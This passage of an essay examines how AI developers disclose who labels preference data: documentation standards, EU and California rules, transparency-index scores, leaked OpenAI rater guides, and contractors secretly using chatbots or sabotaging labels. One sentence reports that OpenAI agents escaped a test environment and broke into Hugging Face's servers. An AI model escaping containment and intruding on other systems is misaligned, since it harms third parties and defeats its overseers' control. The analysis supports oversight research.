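An evaluator inside a company also depends on what employees are willing to say. In October 2026, a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees there could talk.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they addressed the letter to three of OpenAI's own oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee.

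OpenAI responded publicly the next day. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It did not give more specific reasons.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored,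 and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

These accounts are partly compatible. Someone can share information for safety reasons and still break a confidentiality policy, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see what the researchers shared, what the policy allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

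If Korbak's account is right, his job required him both to help an outside investigator and to protect the company's information, and these mandates conflicted. An employee in that position can expect more trouble for saying too much than for saying too little. According to the letter, the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter comes from people in a dispute with their former employer, so it is weak evidence of how widespread that fear is. But if employees become more cautious, evaluators could miss problems even when nothing is redacted or vetoed.

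## What developers disclose about who labelled the data

Outside evaluators mostly examine a finished model or its training. To find out whose judgments shaped the reward, they would also need label provenance, which is a record of who gave each label, who they worked for, what instructions they were given and what they were paid.

Suppose an assistant is trained on 100,000 comparisons, 70,000 from an insurer's compliance reviewers and 30,000 from patient advocates. If every comparison carries a code for its source, an auditor can train a separate reward model on each group's labels and see where the two models disagree. A researcher can compare agreement within each group and across groups. The developer can give the two groups equal weight by counting each reviewer's comparison 0.71 times and each advocate's 1.67 times. Without the codes, none of them can do this, because they can't tell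 which group made each comparison.

### What the documentation standards cover

Researchers have proposed standard forms for describing datasets since 2018. Bender and Friedman observed in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) that papers rarely said more about raters than whether they were experts or crowdworkers. Their form covers the age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training of both the raters and whoever wrote the guidelines.

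None of those fields is for a rater's job or loyalties, but the people filling in the form can still include such information if they think it worth mentioning. One of Bender and Friedman's two worked examples describes the hate speech data that Waseem had activists and crowdworkers label. Under the heading for why the dataset exists, they mention that the activists were chosen for their attitudes to intersectional feminism.

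Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021) set out a revised version in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. It adds the raters' pay, the agreement between raters, any labels that software produced and links to the guidelines. Under this version, authors should also state explicitly when they don't know something.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its limits. Its questions cover who created a dataset and "on behalf of which entity", who funded it, what kind of workers collected it and how much they were paid. The question about the entity is close to asking which side a rater represented, but it concerns the dataset's creator. An insurer could answer it truthfully without mentioning that some of its raters represented patients.

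*CrowdWorkSheets*, by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), contains the most detailed questions for dataset builders about labelling. They cover the exact instructions, the platform, the pay, any analysis of disagreement, how individual answers became final labels, and whether the builders sought out or screened out particular perspectives. In an invented example, the builders recruit people who have experienced online harassment and reject anyone who fails to mark certain tweets as toxic. An honest answer like this would reveal a good deal about the raters' mandate, although no question directly covers who employs the raters or which side they serve.

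| Information | Where the forms cover it |
|---|---|
| Raters' demographics | Both versions of data statements, and CrowdWorkSheets |
| Employer or side served | Datasheets, for the dataset's creator |
| Instructions | The revised data statements, by a link, and CrowdWorkSheets, in full |
| Pay | Datasheets, the revised data statements and CrowdWorkSheets |
| Agreement between raters | The revised data statements and CrowdWorkSheets |
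| How disputes were settled | CrowdWorkSheets, through the question on final labels, but not who settled them |

Forms such as datasheets describe a dataset as a whole, so a developer could complete all of them and still release comparisons that nobody can sort by the rater's role. Gebru and colleagues say datasheets are not meant to track provenance or prove what a dataset contains.

It is also unclear how often anyone fills in the forms. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) presents datasheets and model cards, a similar form for trained models, as popular because each has more than 2,000 citations. But citations measure academic interest, and the only practical adoption the paper mentions is of model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still urges organisations to require a datasheet before registering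 any training dataset.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request. The accompanying Code of Practice includes a standard form for this documentation. The form calls for a description of how the developer obtained and selected its data, including the methods and resources used for annotation. A developer could reasonably describe its raters' instructions there, but the form has no separate field for the raters' roles or for who settled their disputes.

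The Act also requires a public summary of training content. The summary's template groups data by source, such as public datasets, third parties, web crawling, users and AI models. A vendor's comparisons might count as third-party data, but the developer doesn't have to say who made them or under what instructions.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Among other points, the summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their purpose, whether they contain personal information, and, for labelled data, the types of label. A developer could presumably meet the last requirement by listing "preferred" and "rejected", without disclosing who chose between them.

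| Rule | Who can read the result | Raters' roles | Raters' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | The AI Office, on request | No specific field | Partly, as an annotation method |
| EU training-content summary | Anyone | Not required | Not required |
| California's AB 2013 | Anyone | Not required | Not required |

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) expected the EU summary to make companies more open about training data, and noted that penalties would apply from August 2026. The Code also encourages companies to consider publishing parts of their documentation. The hospital group would not learn from either whether reviewers or advocates had labelled the insurer's data, unless the insurer volunteered it.

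### What companies disclose

The index scores AI companies on 100 points of disclosure. Of the 12 points on how a company acquires data, three concern human data: its main sources, the instructions the developer gave, and the workers' pay, location and protections.

| Company | Points for data acquisition, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 12 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 |
| Writer | 7 |
| Google, Meta | 4 each |
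| Anthropic | 3 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each |
| OpenAI | 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 |

IBM therefore earned all three points on human data, and the companies in the bottom row earned none. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a scoresheet from Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, gives OpenAI zero for both instructions and labour practices. These scores cover the main models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

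A developer can earn a point on the index even if the public can't read the instructions its raters read. If a vendor manages the raters, the developer has to disclose only what it told the vendor, and the vendor may have written its own guide. Wan and colleagues also generally award a point when a developer explains that a contract forbids disclosure. No point depends on the raters' roles or on who settles their disagreements.

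The average score across all 100 points fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the criteria changed and became stricter. Some companies also withdrew information. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 with its raters' separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, but it released no such report for Llama 4 and lost its point for instructions. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

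The 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, and DeepSeek's report on V4, add little. They disclose that people still label replies and attack models, but not how many labels each task produced or how the companies resolved conflicts between labels.

Buyers may have more influence than the public over what developers disclose. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing data, computing and other inputs. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and so want to know how the developer made it. A hospital group could require a developer by contract to disclose who labelled the data, even if the law doesn't.

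### What the leaked documents added

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media described unpublished instructions for OpenAI's raters in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026). The article drew on leaked guides, Slack channels and real prompts, and on an interview with someone who works on the prompts. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what they think the user wants from each prompt, then rate and critique several replies.

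One guide says that an excellent reply should meet the user's intent helpfully and accurately, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. The same rater therefore has to reward warmth and penalise flattery, and how the rater distinguishes them affects the model. The guide's wording can help outsiders understand the labels, but it is public only because someone leaked it.

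Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's "memories", which may include their past uses of ChatGPT and where they live. If OpenAI uses these ratings to train a reward model without giving it the same summary, the summary is hidden context. A rater might prefer a simple answer because the user appears to be a beginner, but the reward model would learn only that raters prefer simple answers.

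The reports caused more concern about users' privacy than about raters' mandates. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs conversations through a filter that removes personal information, though the company admits the filter makes mistakes. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data. OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after publication. Even if OpenAI fully complied with that duty, users would learn only that someone may read their chats, not what the reader's job is.

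### When a "human" label comes from an AI

A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some contractors had been letting AI do their work. Three contractors on OpenAI projects spoke to 404 Media anonymously. One said using AI was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

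Nobody has published how often raters use chatbots to do their work. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught," but that doesn't count those who weren't caught. Reviewers aren't allowed to use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable. Instead they look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and tasks finished suspiciously fast. The first two clues can appear only in written critiques, so they can't expose a rater who asks a chatbot which reply is better and then selects that reply.

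"Human" is therefore best read as a description of the contract, under which a company paid a person for the label and told them not to use AI. A label made with AI may still be good, and some developers choose AI graders deliberately, but those developers pick the model and write its prompt. When a contractor secretly uses a chatbot, the developer doesn't know which model rated the replies or how it was prompted. If the chatbot is the developer's own, the company may be paying to train its model on that model's own ratings.

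Agreement between raters won't reliably reveal that some labels came from a chatbot. Suppose two people agree on 65% of pairs when chance agreement is 50%, for a kappa of 0.30. Then suppose a single chatbot supplies a fifth of all labels, always gives the same verdict on a pair, and agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. Agreement rises to 66.4% and kappa to 0.33, too small a change to notice. If the chatbot supplies half of the labels, kappa rises to about 0.48, and the developer might attribute the increase to better rater training.

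Secret AI use by raters could also distort how a conflict between mandates appears in the data. If an advocate and a gatekeeper paste the MRI pair into the same chatbot without mentioning their jobs, they will tend to submit the same answer, and their unresolved conflict will not show up. If they do mention their jobs, the chatbot may exaggerate the difference, as the model perhaps did when told to judge business plans as an activist or a founder.

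A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst output on purpose. Anthropic's early red-teamers also picked the worse reply, but the developers knew this and reversed the labels, which they can't do for sabotage they don't know about. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, and the effect is indeed small if only a few people do it independently. If 73% of honest raters prefer A and 5% of all raters reverse their choices, A's share falls to 70.7% and the best-fitting score gap falls from about 1 to 0.88.

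### A minimal record

A useful record could be short. The developer would write one entry for each label source and attach that source's code to every comparison it labelled. This invented entry is for compliance reviewers who labelled data for an insurer's assistant. The developer combined their labels with those of patient advocates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Gatekeeper: reviews replies to customers for unsupported or risky statements |
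| Employer | A staffing firm working for the insurer, which can remove any rater |
| Instruction version | 3.2, dated 4 May 2026, with the full text on file |
| Pay basis | $38 an hour; suspension for less than 80% agreement with reference labels written by the compliance team |
| Share of labels | 30,000 of 50,000 collected (60%); 28,000 of 40,000 used in training (70%) |
| Agreement across roles | On 400 shared items, kappa was 0.72 among gatekeepers, 0.68 among advocates and 0.18 between the two |
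| Who adjudicated | The insurer's head of compliance, who settled 240 disputes, 204 of them in the gatekeepers' favour |

The two figures for share of labels show that the developer's quality filter removed more of the advocates' work than the gatekeepers'. It discarded 8,000 of the advocates' 20,000 comparisons (40%) and 2,000 of the gatekeepers' 30,000 (7%). Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the advocates agreed with each other nearly as often as the gatekeepers did. The last row shows that one side's manager settled the disputes and decided 85% of them in that side's favour. Readers may still think the insurer was entitled to do all this, but the disclosure gives them the facts they need to debate it.

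This entry needs new labels only for the 400 shared items, since the payroll, instructions and dispute log should already exist. After the dismissals 404 Media reported, a careful developer would also record whether raters were allowed to use AI, how it checked, and how many labels it removed as a result. A company could still mislead readers by calling its gatekeepers "quality reviewers" and leaving out the suspension rule, so an auditor would need to compare a sample of entries with the contracts and instructions, and perhaps interview some raters.

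### Privacy, secrecy and manipulation

Raters have good reasons to keep their details private. Bender and colleagues advise reporting demographics for a whole dataset rather than for each person, and giving ranges instead of exact figures for small groups. Totals work for age or ethnicity, but a record of roles is useless if nobody can tell which labels came from which side. Source codes are a reasonable compromise because they link each label to a group rather than a person.

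The compromise doesn't protect raters in very small groups. If an insurer employed only two patient advocates, their manager could easily guess which of them had rejected the company's preferred answer. For small groups, the developer could give the coded comparisons only to an auditor and publish only the summary entry. Merging the advocates with another group would also protect them, but it would hide the disagreement that the record is meant to show.

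Companies mostly object to disclosure on grounds of secrecy. Anthropic's explanation for 27 of the index's 100 points was that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects competitive advantages. This is plausible for detailed instructions, which take time to develop and could be copied by a rival. It is much less plausible for information such as gatekeepers' 70% share of the comparisons or the compliance manager's role in settling disputes. IBM's full score shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business, although IBM may have less to lose than a laboratory competing to build the strongest model. A developer could publish every field except the text of the instructions, and show that text to auditors under a confidentiality agreement.

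Google told the index that disclosing training data and how it acquires the data could help people poison the data by planting harmful examples in it. Provenance records carry a related risk because they could help advocates lie effectively. They could also show a saboteur which vendor to apply to. The developer can reduce both risks by publishing the record after it has finished collecting labels, and by leaving out the vendor's name and the signs it uses to detect cheating. The leaked instructions for Mercor-style checks similarly forbid reviewers from telling a rater why they suspect the rater used AI.

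Secrecy also carries a risk of manipulation, because an insurer that fills a project with its own reviewers gains most when outsiders can't see who they work for.
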